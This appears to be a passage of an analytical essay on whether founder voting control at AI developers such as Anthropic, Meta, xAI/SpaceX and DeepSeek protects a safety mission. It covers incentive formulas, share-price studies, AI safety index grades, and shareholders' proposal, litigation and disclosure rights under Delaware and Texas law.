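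A high price could even be a slightly bad sign for safety. Anthropic has warned investors that its founders may put other goals first. If buyers expected the company to give up much of its profit for safety, they would presumably pay less for the shares. Buyers who value the company at $2.2 trillion seem to expect either that caution will cost little or that Anthropic will not often choose it when it costs a lot.

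## Does founder control protect a safety mission?

Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the general vote, so whether the company chooses caution when caution is expensive depends partly on them. The company defends this arrangement by saying they are best placed to look after its mission. In 2004, Google's founders gave a more ordinary reason, telling prospective shareholders that unequal votes would let them plan for the long term without outside pressure. Both companies asked investors to trust that founders with more freedom would make better decisions.

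Applied to safety, the argument for founder control has five premises:

1. If ordinary shareholders controlled a frontier developer, they would press it to move fast at the expense of caution.
2. The founders care more about safety than those shareholders do.
3. The founders will go on caring for as long as they have control.
4. When caution is expensive, the founders will use their freedom to choose it.
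5. Nobody else who could realistically have control would do better.

The conclusion needs all five. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be only about a third. (They aren't really independent, because founders who care deeply today are also more likely to care in ten years, so the combined chance would be somewhat higher.)

### Would shareholders push for speed?

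Goshen and Hamdani make the main academic defense of founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*. They argue that founders want control mostly to pursue an "idiosyncratic vision", a strategy they believe will earn above-market returns, though they can't prove this to outsiders. Such a strategy takes years. If a product is late, investors can't tell whether the founder has met a temporary obstacle or is hiding a failure, so they may end a project that would have succeeded.

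Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first car company wanted to sell cars at once, but Ford insisted on perfecting the design, and the investors eventually shut the company down. At his second company he again resisted going into production, and the investors replaced him. He insisted on keeping control of his third, the Ford Motor Company. Goshen and Hamdani concede that Ford's story doesn't show founders are always right, since the second company, renamed Cadillac, did well without him.

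A developer that delays a model for safety testing could have the same trouble as Ford. Investors would see that the model was late, but they could not easily tell whether the tests had found something alarming or the model was worse than a rival's. The developer might not want to publish details that could help attackers. A founder with most of the votes could delay the model without having to convince investors.

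However, Goshen and Hamdani's theory supports founder control over safety only when caution eventually makes shareholders money. It assumes that founder and investors both want the highest return but disagree about how to get it, and that investors will receive their proportional share if the founder turns out to be right. The theory can justify a three-month delay that prevents a ruinous scandal, but not a delay that protects strangers from harm nobody would ever have traced to the company, because shareholders would only lose money. Anthropic has warned investors that its founders' decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests even in the long term, so it is asking them to accept more than the theory supports.

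The theory is also mainly about controllers who hold most of a company's shares as well as most of its votes. Liang Wenfeng holds both at DeepSeek, but Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders do not at their companies.

It is also unclear how impatient shareholders are. Goshen and Hamdani cite evidence that stock markets favor quick profits but acknowledge that other researchers dispute it. AI investors have so far accepted long waits, including a reported five-year lock-up at DeepSeek.

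Some shareholders have a financial reason to want caution. An index fund owns a little of almost every listed company, so it would lose money if one developer's model damaged the others. In the earlier example, skipping some tests raises the developer's expected value by $8 billion and costs everyone else $20 billion on average. A fund that owned 5% of the developer and 5% of everything at risk would gain $400 million and lose $1 billion. In practice this incentive would be weaker, because much of the harm would fall on people rather than on listed companies.

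Hedge funds are a greater worry. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) says their managers have strong incentives to take high risks because their pay depends largely on investment returns. But it warns that a founder who is also chief executive may expose a company to excessive risk by pursuing a costly and fanciful vision.

Founder control can also block shareholders who want more caution. De Fontenay points out in *Shareholder Control and the Delaware Dilemma* that a controlling founder can ignore proposals that would lower the company's value, while an ordinary board that did so might lose the next election. This is an advantage if the only goal is a higher share price, but a proposal for longer safety testing could well lower the company's value.

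Shareholders would probably push for more speed than a very cautious founder wants, especially if a rival was ahead. But pressure from the rival itself may be greater, and voting control doesn't protect a founder from it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies' safety practices, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits, and some cited competitors. Anthropic backed away from its promise months before its stock market listing, when it had no public shareholders to satisfy.

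### Do founders care more, and will they go on caring?

The best evidence that founders care about safety comes from Anthropic. Besides limiting the release of Mythos Preview, the company refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute still criticized it for "questionable military engagements". Ordinary shareholders might have made the same choice, but few would have done so willingly.

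The founders of AI companies are probably more optimistic about the risks of frontier AI than most people who have thought about them, because somebody who thought it too dangerous to build would not have started a company to build it. They may be right, but a founder who cares a great deal about safety can still underestimate how dangerous a model is and release it.

The premise that founders care more about safety than other shareholders do looks weaker at other companies. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI, which Elon Musk controls, had a meaningful safety team. DeepSeek had not published a safety framework, a document that explains how a developer will test for severe risks and respond to them. Liang reportedly told investors that the company was only interested in making AI more intelligent. If a founder cares less about safety than the average shareholder does,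 founder control is worse for safety than shareholder control.

Founders usually get voting control for reasons unrelated to a safety mission. De Fontenay attributes the spread of founder control to looser rules on raising private money and decades of abundant capital. Founders can now keep their companies private for longer, so they can demand better terms when they go public. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) adds that venture capital often supplies the money a company needs before its listing, so the founder no longer has to give up control to raise it. Founders can therefore get much the same terms whether they want to protect the public or get rich.

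Even sincere founders may change. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that the benefits of a founder's control tend to shrink over time while its costs grow. The best leader for a young company may be a poor one twenty years later, when the technology has changed or the founder has aged. Their example is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties while his mental capacity was being disputed in a lawsuit.

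A company can drop its commitments much sooner than that. Musk's xAI began in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company in Nevada and became a benefit corporation the next month, with the purpose of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It quietly dropped that status in May 2024 but, according to the Future of Life Institute, kept describing itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025. If Musk already had the control over xAI that he has over SpaceX today, no shareholder could have stopped the change.

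The values of whoever controls a company can change, whether that is a founder, public shareholders or a trust. Shareholders come and go every day, and a trust that elects its own successors can slowly become something its creators would not recognize. It therefore matters who can correct the change. Anthropic's trust can use its board majority to dismiss a chief executive who has lost interest in safety, unless the founders and employees can override the trust. At Meta, nobody can outvote Zuckerberg. A sunset clause on his extra votes would help, although such a clause would also take control from a founder who had stayed careful.

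### What a small stake does to a founder's choices

A founder who wants to protect the public may also have private interests that conflict with that goal. In a company without a controlling owner, shareholders can replace a manager who serves private interests. A majority owner can't be removed but bears most of the cost of a bad decision. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2018) explains that a founder with most of the votes but few of the economic rights lacks both of these reasons to be careful.

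They express the problem in a formula. Suppose a founder has a fraction α of a company's economic rights and is considering a choice that costs the company L but gives the founder a private benefit worth B. The founder comes out ahead if:

B > αL, or equivalently L < B/α

In their example, the private benefit is worth $100 million. A founder with 25% of the economic rights would accept a loss to the company of up to $400 million to get it. If the founder sells down to 5%, the limit rises to $2 billion.

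Now suppose α is 2% and the choice costs an AI company $15 billion. The founder bears $300 million of the loss, and the other shareholders bear $14.7 billion. The founder still gains overall if the choice brings them a private benefit worth more than $300 million. That benefit could be money, for example if the founder steers a contract to another business they own. It could also be harder to measure, such as remaining chief executive, gaining political influence or being famous for building a certain system first.

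The table applies the same $15 billion loss to the controllers of several AI companies. It is only an illustration, since $15 billion would be a much larger share of DeepSeek's value than of the other companies' value.

| Controller | Economic rights | Part of a $15 billion loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liang Wenfeng (DeepSeek) | 64–67% | About $10 billion |
| Elon Musk (SpaceX) | About 42% | $6.3 billion |
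| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 13.4% | $2.0 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders, now | 9.3% | $1.4 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders, after giving away 80% | 1.9% | About $280 million |
| Anthropic's trustees | None | Nothing |

By this measure, the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity makes Anthropic's governance worse for investors, because each founder would then bear only about $40 million of the loss.

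But a small stake also reduces what a safety pause costs the founder. Suppose the $15 billion is the cost of holding back a dangerous model, and the "private benefit" is the founder's wish to avoid harming people. A founder with 2% of the economic rights would lose $300 million from the pause, while one with 60% would lose $9 billion. A founder willing to lose $1 billion to prevent the harm would accept a pause that cost the company up to $50 billion with a 2% stake, but only about $1.7 billion with a 60% stake.

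A founder with a small stake also has less financial incentive to rush a release. If releasing early would earn the company an extra $10 billion, the founder's share would be $200 million with a 2% stake and $6 billion with a 60% stake.

Ambition can make a founder with a small stake more willing to take risks, because selling shares reduces the founder's portion of any loss but not the glory of being first. Suppose releasing a model early has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that wipes $500 billion off the company's value, an average loss of $5 billion. A founder with a 2% stake expects to lose $100 million, and one with 60% expects to lose $3 billion. If both value being first at $500 million, only the founder with the smaller stake releases the model.

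The formula does not show whether a small stake is good or bad for safety. A small stake gives the founder's other motives more weight relative to money, which helps if those motives are mostly about preventing harm but is dangerous if they are mostly about winning.

Two things limit the effect of a giving pledge. A founder who has promised shares to a charity and wants it to receive as much as possible still minds if they lose value. And people as rich as these founders may hardly notice the money at stake anyway. After giving away 80%, each of Anthropic's founders would still have shares worth $5.7 billion at the early December price, and a $40 million loss would be 0.7% of that.

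Some scholars think a gap between votes and economic rights can be good for investors as well. De Fontenay describes a model by Gilson and Schwartz in which a founder keeps control but receives only the share of profits that produces the best combination of founder effort and investor money. Albert Choi argues that private benefits can keep a founder committed to a company for longer. The satisfaction of pursuing a mission could well be one of these benefits, and might keep a safety-minded founder from leaving.

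Bebchuk and Kastiel also mention a possible advantage of small stakes. A founder with most of their wealth in one company may avoid risks that diversified shareholders want the company to take, and a smaller stake may make the founder less cautious. For a frontier developer this may be a drawback, since some of the risks fall on people outside the company.

Controllers with very small stakes may become more common. Bebchuk and Kastiel found that the governance documents of most dual-class companies would let the controller keep control with less than 10% of the equity, and a sizable fraction with less than 5%. The two founders of Snap, which owns Snapchat, each had about 18% after the company went public, and could have sold down to 1.4% each and still controlled it.

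Delaware also made private benefits easier to obtain in 2025, when it relaxed its rules on deals between a company and its controlling shareholder so that more of them can avoid review by a judge. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Controllers Unbound*, expect this to give controllers substantial private benefits and to cost public investors even more. The new rules raise B in the formula. If the amount a founder with a 2% stake can extract rises from $100 million to $200 million, the company loss the founder would accept rises from $5 billion to $10 billion.

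This is a prediction rather than a measured result. De Fontenay calls it "anyone's guess" whether shareholders' returns will suffer or benefit, and points out that strict rules could drive founders to other states or lead them to keep their companies private.

### What studies of share prices found

In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders had on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic rights. Company value rose with insiders' share of the economic rights and fell with their share of the votes, as Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula would suggest. The result was statistically weaker when the researchers tried to account for companies choosing their own share structure.

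A 2004 draft of that study found that companies tended to grow more slowly and invest less where insiders had more votes, and were more aggressive where insiders had more economic rights. The authors interpreted the lower investment as a sign of entrenched managers, and a manager who neglects research might neglect safety research too. The finding is therefore at most a hint that voting control lets founders slow down and that a financial stake makes them hurry.

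The effect of dual-class shares on a company's value also seems to change as the company ages. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched American dual-class companies that had gone public since 1980 with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies were worth more at first, but after roughly six to nine years this premium became a discount. If Anthropic and SpaceX followed the average pattern, their discounts would begin between 2032 and 2035. Alphabet and Meta are well past that age and have done extremely well, so the average is a poor guide to any single company.

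Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), whose results Bebchuk and Kastiel cite, reached a different conclusion about the early years. They found that dual-class companies traded at lower prices than single-class ones when they went public and for at least the next five years, and they attributed this to shareholders' inability to replace the managers. The two studies covered different companies and periods, which may explain some of the disagreement.

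Jay Ritter's figures, which go back to 1980, favor founders more clearly. Lichtenberg reports that in the three years after listing, dual-class technology companies outperformed similar stocks by some 19 percentage points, while single-class ones lagged by 2.4 points. The difference has at least three possible explanations. Founders may run young companies better when nobody can interfere. Or the most promising companies may attract so many investors that their founders can insist on extra votes, in which case the votes are a result of success rather than its cause. Or investors may have worried too much about the votes at the start and paid too little for the shares, which would make later returns look good.

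Ritter's three-year returns also end before the age at which Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that the advantage disappears, so both results can be right. De Fontenay thinks it is very hard to say at what point a controller's power starts to reduce a company's value.

All of these studies measure share value, not safety. They help to show whether founders look after their investors' money, which is useful to a pension fund deciding whether to buy Meta shares, but they provide almost no evidence of whether founders look after everyone else. Measured by share value, a successful safety pause would look like a failure. If a controlling founder gave up $15 billion to prevent a disaster and succeeded, the data would show only the company's loss.

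### Who else could have control?

Even if founders care more about safety than shareholders do, and continue to, founder control is still a bad choice if someone else would use the same power better. The realistic alternatives at present are an ordinary board, a trust like Anthropic's and a nonprofit like OpenAI's.

Founders can carry out an unpopular decision more easily than trustees or nonprofit directors can. They usually understand the technology better, and their staff are more likely to follow them. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. A founder who announced a six-month pause would probably lose fewer researchers than outside trustees who ordered one. But the same loyalty would also help a founder who wanted to ignore a safety team's warnings.

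One apparent weakness in the case for giving founders a majority of the votes is that it gives them more power than a safety mission requires. The mission needs someone who can stop a dangerous release, but it doesn't need anyone who can force a release through, and a founder with control can usually do both. OpenAI's safety committee can block a release but cannot order one. If the committee blocks a release by mistake, the company loses time and money, but a founder who mistakenly rushes one out could do much more harm.

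A founder might reply that a committee can't pursue a mission just by blocking decisions. Anthropic argues that safety research needs access to the best models, and someone has to decide to build those models and raise the money for them. An ordinary chief executive could do that too, but shareholders might remove one who spent heavily on research with no clear profit. Founder control is therefore easiest to defend when founders run the company and an independent body can stop them. Anthropic's structure comes fairly close to this, if the trust fills its board seats and the founders cannot easily override the trust.

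### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most direct comparison of safety practices at companies with different kinds of control. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They gave each company letter grades, which the institute converted into scores from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+) and averaged.

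The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before Anthropic's founders had their special share. Earlier sections described who controls each of the six companies in the table. The last column averages the five letter grades other than governance, so it is slightly less precise than the official score.

| Company | Who had control at the time | Overall score | Without governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
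| Anthropic | No single holder; the trust could elect four of seven directors | 2.66 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | 2.28 | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through Alphabet | 2.01 | 2.0 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1.32 | 1.0 |
| xAI | Elon Musk | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | 0.47 | 0.3 |

(The other three companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.33.)

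The two companies with a trust or a nonprofit average 2.47, and the four under founder control average 1.11. If control made no difference, those two would rank first and second by chance one time in 15. This mildly suggests that control matters, but there are good reasons not to rely on it.

Part of the result is circular because one of the indicators is the company's structure, and the experts could give Anthropic and OpenAI credit for having a trust or a nonprofit. Without the governance grades, the order stays the same, but the lead of nonprofit-controlled OpenAI over founder-controlled Google DeepMind falls from 0.27 to about 0.1.

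It is also unclear whether the trust led to the grades. People who worry about AI are more likely to set up a trust and to test their models carefully, so they might have earned the same grades with ordinary shares.

The companies differ in many other ways. DeepSeek is Chinese and works under different rules. DeepSeek and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, while the other four did. The index counts answering the survey as a separate indicator, and companies that publish more give the experts more to praise. The scores therefore partly measure openness, so a company with excellent private safeguards could score badly.

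Companies under founder control also differ from one another. Google DeepMind scored 1.54 points more than DeepSeek, a larger gap than the one between the two groups' averages. Grades can also change while control stays the same. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, although Zuckerberg and Musk controlled their companies throughout.

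Anthropic could offer a better test, because the institute publishes its index twice a year and can compare the company's grades before and after its founders received their extra votes. But the company gained public shareholders at the same time, so if its grade changes, it will be difficult to tell which of the two was responsible.

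## What shareholders without control can still do

Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders of Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX, but they can still put proposals on the ballot, sue, sell their shares and lobby the stock exchanges. Most of these rights exist to protect investors' money, so they help with AI safety mainly when carelessness about safety also costs shareholders money, or when a company has misled them.

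### Proposals that cannot pass

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, lets small shareholders put a proposal to a vote at a listed company's annual meeting. Someone who has held $2,000 of the company's stock for three years qualifies. Most proposals are only advisory, so the board may ignore them even if they pass.

Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet regularly propose one vote per share. In May 2026, the proposal at Meta got 1.31 billion votes in favor and 3.65 billion against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Meta does not publish results by class of share, as PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* points out, so support among outside holders has to be estimated. *Meta AGM Results*, by the newsletter writer corpgov, assumes that Mark Zuckerberg cast all of his 3.42 billion votes against, which leaves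 0.23 billion other votes against and puts outside support at 85%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) makes a similar estimate by excluding all of Alphabet's ten-vote shares.

| Proposal in 2026 | Total support | Estimated outside support | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% | Failed |
| Meta: publish results by class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% | Failed |
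| Meta: report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% | Failed |
| Meta: data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% | Failed |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31% | 96% | Failed |

The Alphabet estimate is a little less reliable because the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, don't own all the ten-vote shares, and some of the other holders may have voted in favor.

These votes seem to have had no effect on either company's share structure. Total support at Alphabet was also about 31% in 2023, based on the counts in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), and in 2025, based on those in TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board*. Five months after most outside votes at Meta backed equal voting, the company approved a new class of shares with no voting rights.

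Most outside shareholders apparently opposed the two AI proposals at Meta, so founder control does not explain why the proposals failed. Both concerned data and privacy rather than dangerous capabilities, but the opposition to them is some evidence that giving ordinary shareholders control would not make an AI company more careful.

The right to make proposals is also becoming less secure. In November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that they would stop answering most requests from companies asking whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC's Atkins says no-action policy shift yields few proxy season disruptions*. The change seems to have done little harm so far. *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, said companies excluded proposals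 about as often as before and shareholders filed only six lawsuits over exclusions. But the SEC also planned to propose rescinding Rule 14a-8, which governs shareholder proposals, and leaving the matter to the states, according to Ballotpedia.

State rules on shareholder proposals can be strict, as they are at SpaceX. The company moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and its bylaws use a Texas law that requires shareholders to hold 3% of the voting shares for six months before they can make most proposals. SpaceX's prospectus valued such a stake at about $53 billion. Shareholders making a proposal must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Elon Musk has about 82%, so nobody can meet this requirement without asking him for support.

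### Suing directors or a controlling founder

A shareholder who thinks directors or a founder have harmed the company can bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company. In Delaware a tiny holding is enough, provided the shareholder had it when the harm occurred. In 2024 a Tesla shareholder with nine shares persuaded a Delaware judge to cancel Musk's pay package, although the state's supreme court later restored it.

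Shareholder lawsuits matter most when a founder does business with the company they control. Suppose a founder with 60% of the votes in an AI developer has it pay $10 billion for a chip start-up the founder owns, which is worth $6 billion. The developer loses $4 billion, and the other shareholders can't vote the founder out.

Until 2025, the founder in this example would generally have had to prove in court that the price was fair, unless both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders' votes approved the deal. A Delaware law of March 2025, Senate Bill 21, made either approval sufficient, except in deals that take a company private, as Troutman's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains. If the founder meets the conditions, a court cannot award damages or grant other remedies, such as blocking the deal, according to Skadden's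 *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

A founder will usually prefer the committee's approval to a shareholder vote, because the founder helped elect the directors on the committee, while the other shareholders might reject the deal. Those directors must still be disinterested and well informed, so a shareholder can challenge the deal by showing that they were not.

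The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments to Section 144 of the state's corporation law on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. It rejected a shareholder's argument that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken power away from the state's business court, and it let the law apply to earlier deals. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, connects the ruling to Delaware's worry about companies leaving for other states. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* predicts that judges will dismiss more cases early.

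The pension funds' suit over Meta's non-voting shares may soon test this, because Meta is a Delaware company and a committee of independent directors recommended the plan. If the new law covers the plan, the funds will probably have to show that the committee was not truly independent or informed.

Senate Bill 21 concerns conflicts of interest. It matters less when a founder releases a model too early, since judges already defer to directors on ordinary business decisions. Shareholders' best basis for a lawsuit over safety is a different Delaware rule, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most serious risks. Boeing's shareholders used it after two crashes of the 737 MAX, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. An AI developer's directors could face a similar suit if they had no system for learning of dangerous test results. But they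 would probably win if they had discussed the results and released the model anyway.

### The Texas rules at SpaceX

A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3%, for bringing a derivative suit, according to The Texas Lawbook. SpaceX chose the full 3%, again about $53 billion at the offering price. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it, but in practice several very large institutions would have to join. A federal court has enforced a similar threshold at another Texas company.

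Shareholders who reach the threshold must then show that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Carelessness is not enough, so a suit like the one against Boeing would be much harder to win.

News reports often describe SpaceX as forcing its shareholders into arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case. The prospectus does require arbitration, but only as a fallback:

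1. Shareholders must take almost any dispute with SpaceX or Musk to the Texas Business Court.
2. The dispute goes to arbitration only if another court has refused, in a final judgment, to transfer it to the Business Court.
3. If a court rules that it cannot compel arbitration, the case goes to the federal court in Houston.
4. If that court has no jurisdiction, the case goes to the state courts of Harris County.

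The arbitration fallback may still matter a great deal. Bloomberg Government's commentary *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that SpaceX designed the sequence to send the main federal fraud claims to arbitration, because only federal courts, and not the Business Court, may hear them. SpaceX says the Business Court can hear these claims but admits that this is untested.

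SpaceX's ban on class actions could affect investors more than the arbitration clause, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026) suggests, because it applies in every court as well as in arbitration. Suppose a million investors each lose $500 because of a false statement. Together they have lost $500 million, which would easily pay for good lawyers, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $500. In 2024 securities class actions returned $3.7 billion to investors, against $345 million from SEC enforcement, according to Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*. (Labaton is a law firm that brings such cases.)

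It is unclear whether SpaceX's ban will survive. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* said that someone will certainly challenge it, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Delaware forbids its companies to require arbitration of disputes about their internal affairs, so Anthropic and Meta could not simply copy the arbitration requirement.

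A merger between SpaceX and Tesla, which Musk also runs, would seriously test the Texas rules. Both boards formed committees in October 2026 to consider closer ties, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. If SpaceX overpaid, most of its shareholders could not bring a derivative suit because they would own too little stock. Texas also lets a company ask a judge at the start of a deal to confirm that its committee is independent, and anyone who later disputes that finding needs new facts.

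### Suing over misleading statements

Investors who lose money because a company misstated or hid something important can sue under federal securities law. They need no minimum holding, and the founder's votes don't affect the case.

Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, secretly skips the tests for one, and loses a fifth of its value when this comes out. An investor who held $10,000 of stock has lost $2,000 and may have a good case against the company. The case would be much weaker if the developer had warned that it might shorten its tests. If the share price hadn't fallen, the investor would have no loss to recover, however much the model had harmed other people. These lawsuits therefore encourage companies to be honest about safety, but also to promise less.

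Buyers have an especially strong claim when the error is in the registration statement for a share offering, because they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But they must prove that their own shares came from that offering. This becomes practically impossible once early investors sell older shares on the same market, because nobody can tell the old shares from the new ones. Companies usually stop early investors from selling for 180 days, but SpaceX let many of them sell sooner. *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to the company from the Council of Institutional Investors, criticizes SpaceX for shortening the period to two or three months.

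### Suing over a public purpose

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic or OpenAI can also sue over how its directors balance profit against other interests. The Delaware Code requires the plaintiffs to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%.

At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so a group of 241 people with 100 shares each would qualify. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so without the $2 million alternative the group would need about $30 billion of stock.

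Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier to bring this suit. While the company was private, only shareholders with at least 2% of its stock could sue, a stake worth about $19 billion at its May valuation. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of it is worth about $17 billion, so hardly anyone except the foundation, Microsoft and a few large investors can meet the threshold.

The suit is still hard to win because directors can meet this duty so easily. Under Delaware law, directors without a conflict of interest also do not act in bad faith or disloyally merely by getting the balance wrong, unless the charter provides otherwise. A company can therefore protect them from paying damages, and the plaintiffs' best hope would be a court order. Anthropic's directors would also be unusual defendants. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the other listed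 public benefit corporations are much smaller companies, such as the glasses seller Warby Parker.

People harmed by a model cannot bring this suit if they hold no shares. Suppose a model helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers. Anthropic's directors were supposed to consider the hospital's interests, but the law expressly exempts them from any duty to it. Buying $2 million of shares afterwards probably wouldn't help, because plaintiffs in a derivative suit must normally have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision. The hospital might be able to sue for its own losses under ordinary liability law.

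The law entitles shareholders to a report at least every two years on how well the company has served its public purpose. The board chooses the goals and the standards for measuring them, so it can choose ones the company is likely to meet. Still, a shareholder could use the report to show that directors had ignored their own standards.

### Selling, and lobbying exchanges and index providers

A dissatisfied shareholder in a listed company can sell at any time, unlike DeepSeek's June investors. In an ordinary company, heavy selling lowers the share price, which can attract a buyer who takes over and replaces the managers. Nobody can take over Meta this way, since Zuckerberg would still have most of the votes.

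Shareholders can sell, but this hurts a controlling founder mainly when the company needs to raise money by issuing more shares. The pressure also depends on what investors as a group care about. If a cautious fund sells because it thinks a model is unsafe, and other investors will buy at almost the same price, the founder loses very little and has one fewer critic among the shareholders.

Index funds can't easily sell a company's shares, because they hold whatever is in an index such as the S&P 500. Investors have therefore asked index providers to exclude companies with unequal voting rights. The provider of the S&P 500 stopped admitting such companies in 2017 but dropped the policy in 2023. More recent changes to index rules have made things easier for founders. According to Particle's *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Musk Retains Sweeping Control, Curtails Shareholder Rights*, new fast-entry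 rules could bring index funds' money into SpaceX soon after its listing, whether or not the funds' managers like its governance.

Stock exchanges could refuse to list companies whose founders have permanent extra votes. The Council of Institutional Investors has petitioned the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to make newly listed companies end unequal votes within seven years, unless each class of shareholders votes to keep them. Nasdaq evidently doesn't require this, since SpaceX listed there in June with no expiry date for its unequal votes. An exchange that adopted the rule alone would risk losing large listings to its rival.

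Nasdaq doesn't require controlled companies to have a majority of independent directors, and it lets their insiders choose board candidates and set executives' pay. These companies still need an independent audit committee. SpaceX plans to have insiders on its pay and nominating committees.

Anthropic's only known use of the exemption, Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee, may matter more than it seems. Ortutay reports that the trust can choose three of its four directors by itself but needs the committee's consent to appoint or remove the fourth, and that the founders will probably control the committee. If so, the trust cannot fill or replace a majority of the board without the founders' cooperation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, therefore thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point.

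### What a listing makes public

Shareholders can't use most of these rights well unless they know what the company is doing. A listed company must tell them far more than a private one:

| | Anthropic (listed in the US) | DeepSeek (private) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | Audited every year, with shorter quarterly reports | Not public |
| Ownership and votes | Large holdings and each class's rights | Names and stakes in the company register |
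| Major contracts | Public, with some terms blacked out | Not public |
| Terms for investors | Public | Mostly known from unnamed sources |
| Executives' pay and deals with insiders | Public | Not public |

Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its registration statement, including its contracts with Broadcom and Google. The exhibits also disclosed that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo. One company's listing can also reveal details of another's business. SpaceX's filing showed that Anthropic, then private, was paying $1.25 billion a month for computing, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes.

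Gadinis thinks this openness could influence Anthropic as much as the other mechanisms in its corporate structure. But securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. A worrying test result might have to be disclosed if it threatened revenue or exposed the company to lawsuits, but there is no general duty to publish safety tests, although separate safety laws require some reporting. The financial reports may also become less frequent, because the SEC proposed in May to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026).

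DeepSeek is in some ways the more open of the two, since anyone can download and test its models. Outsiders know much less about its finances and contracts. If it lists in Shanghai in 2027, it will have to publish a prospectus and audited accounts.

### "Buyers were told"

The Council of Institutional Investors argues that investors should have votes in proportion to the money they put into a company. It accepts that founder-led companies can create a lot of value, but objects that SpaceX's unequal votes, exemptions and limits on lawsuits together leave investors with hardly any way to hold the board accountable.

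The companies answer that they told buyers all this in advance. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that "you will not have the same protections" as shareholders elsewhere (quoted in Sen, Kerber and McGee). Anthropic warned that its founders' decisions may conflict with investors' interests. Investors who disliked the terms could offer less or decline to buy.

This is a good answer to a hedge fund that read the prospectus and bought anyway, but a weaker one to someone whose pension is in an index fund, who never chose SpaceX and may not know they own it. SpaceX also treats everyone who acquires a share as having agreed to its limits on lawsuits. Consumer Finance Monitor expects courts to decide whether this counts as real consent, among other questions.

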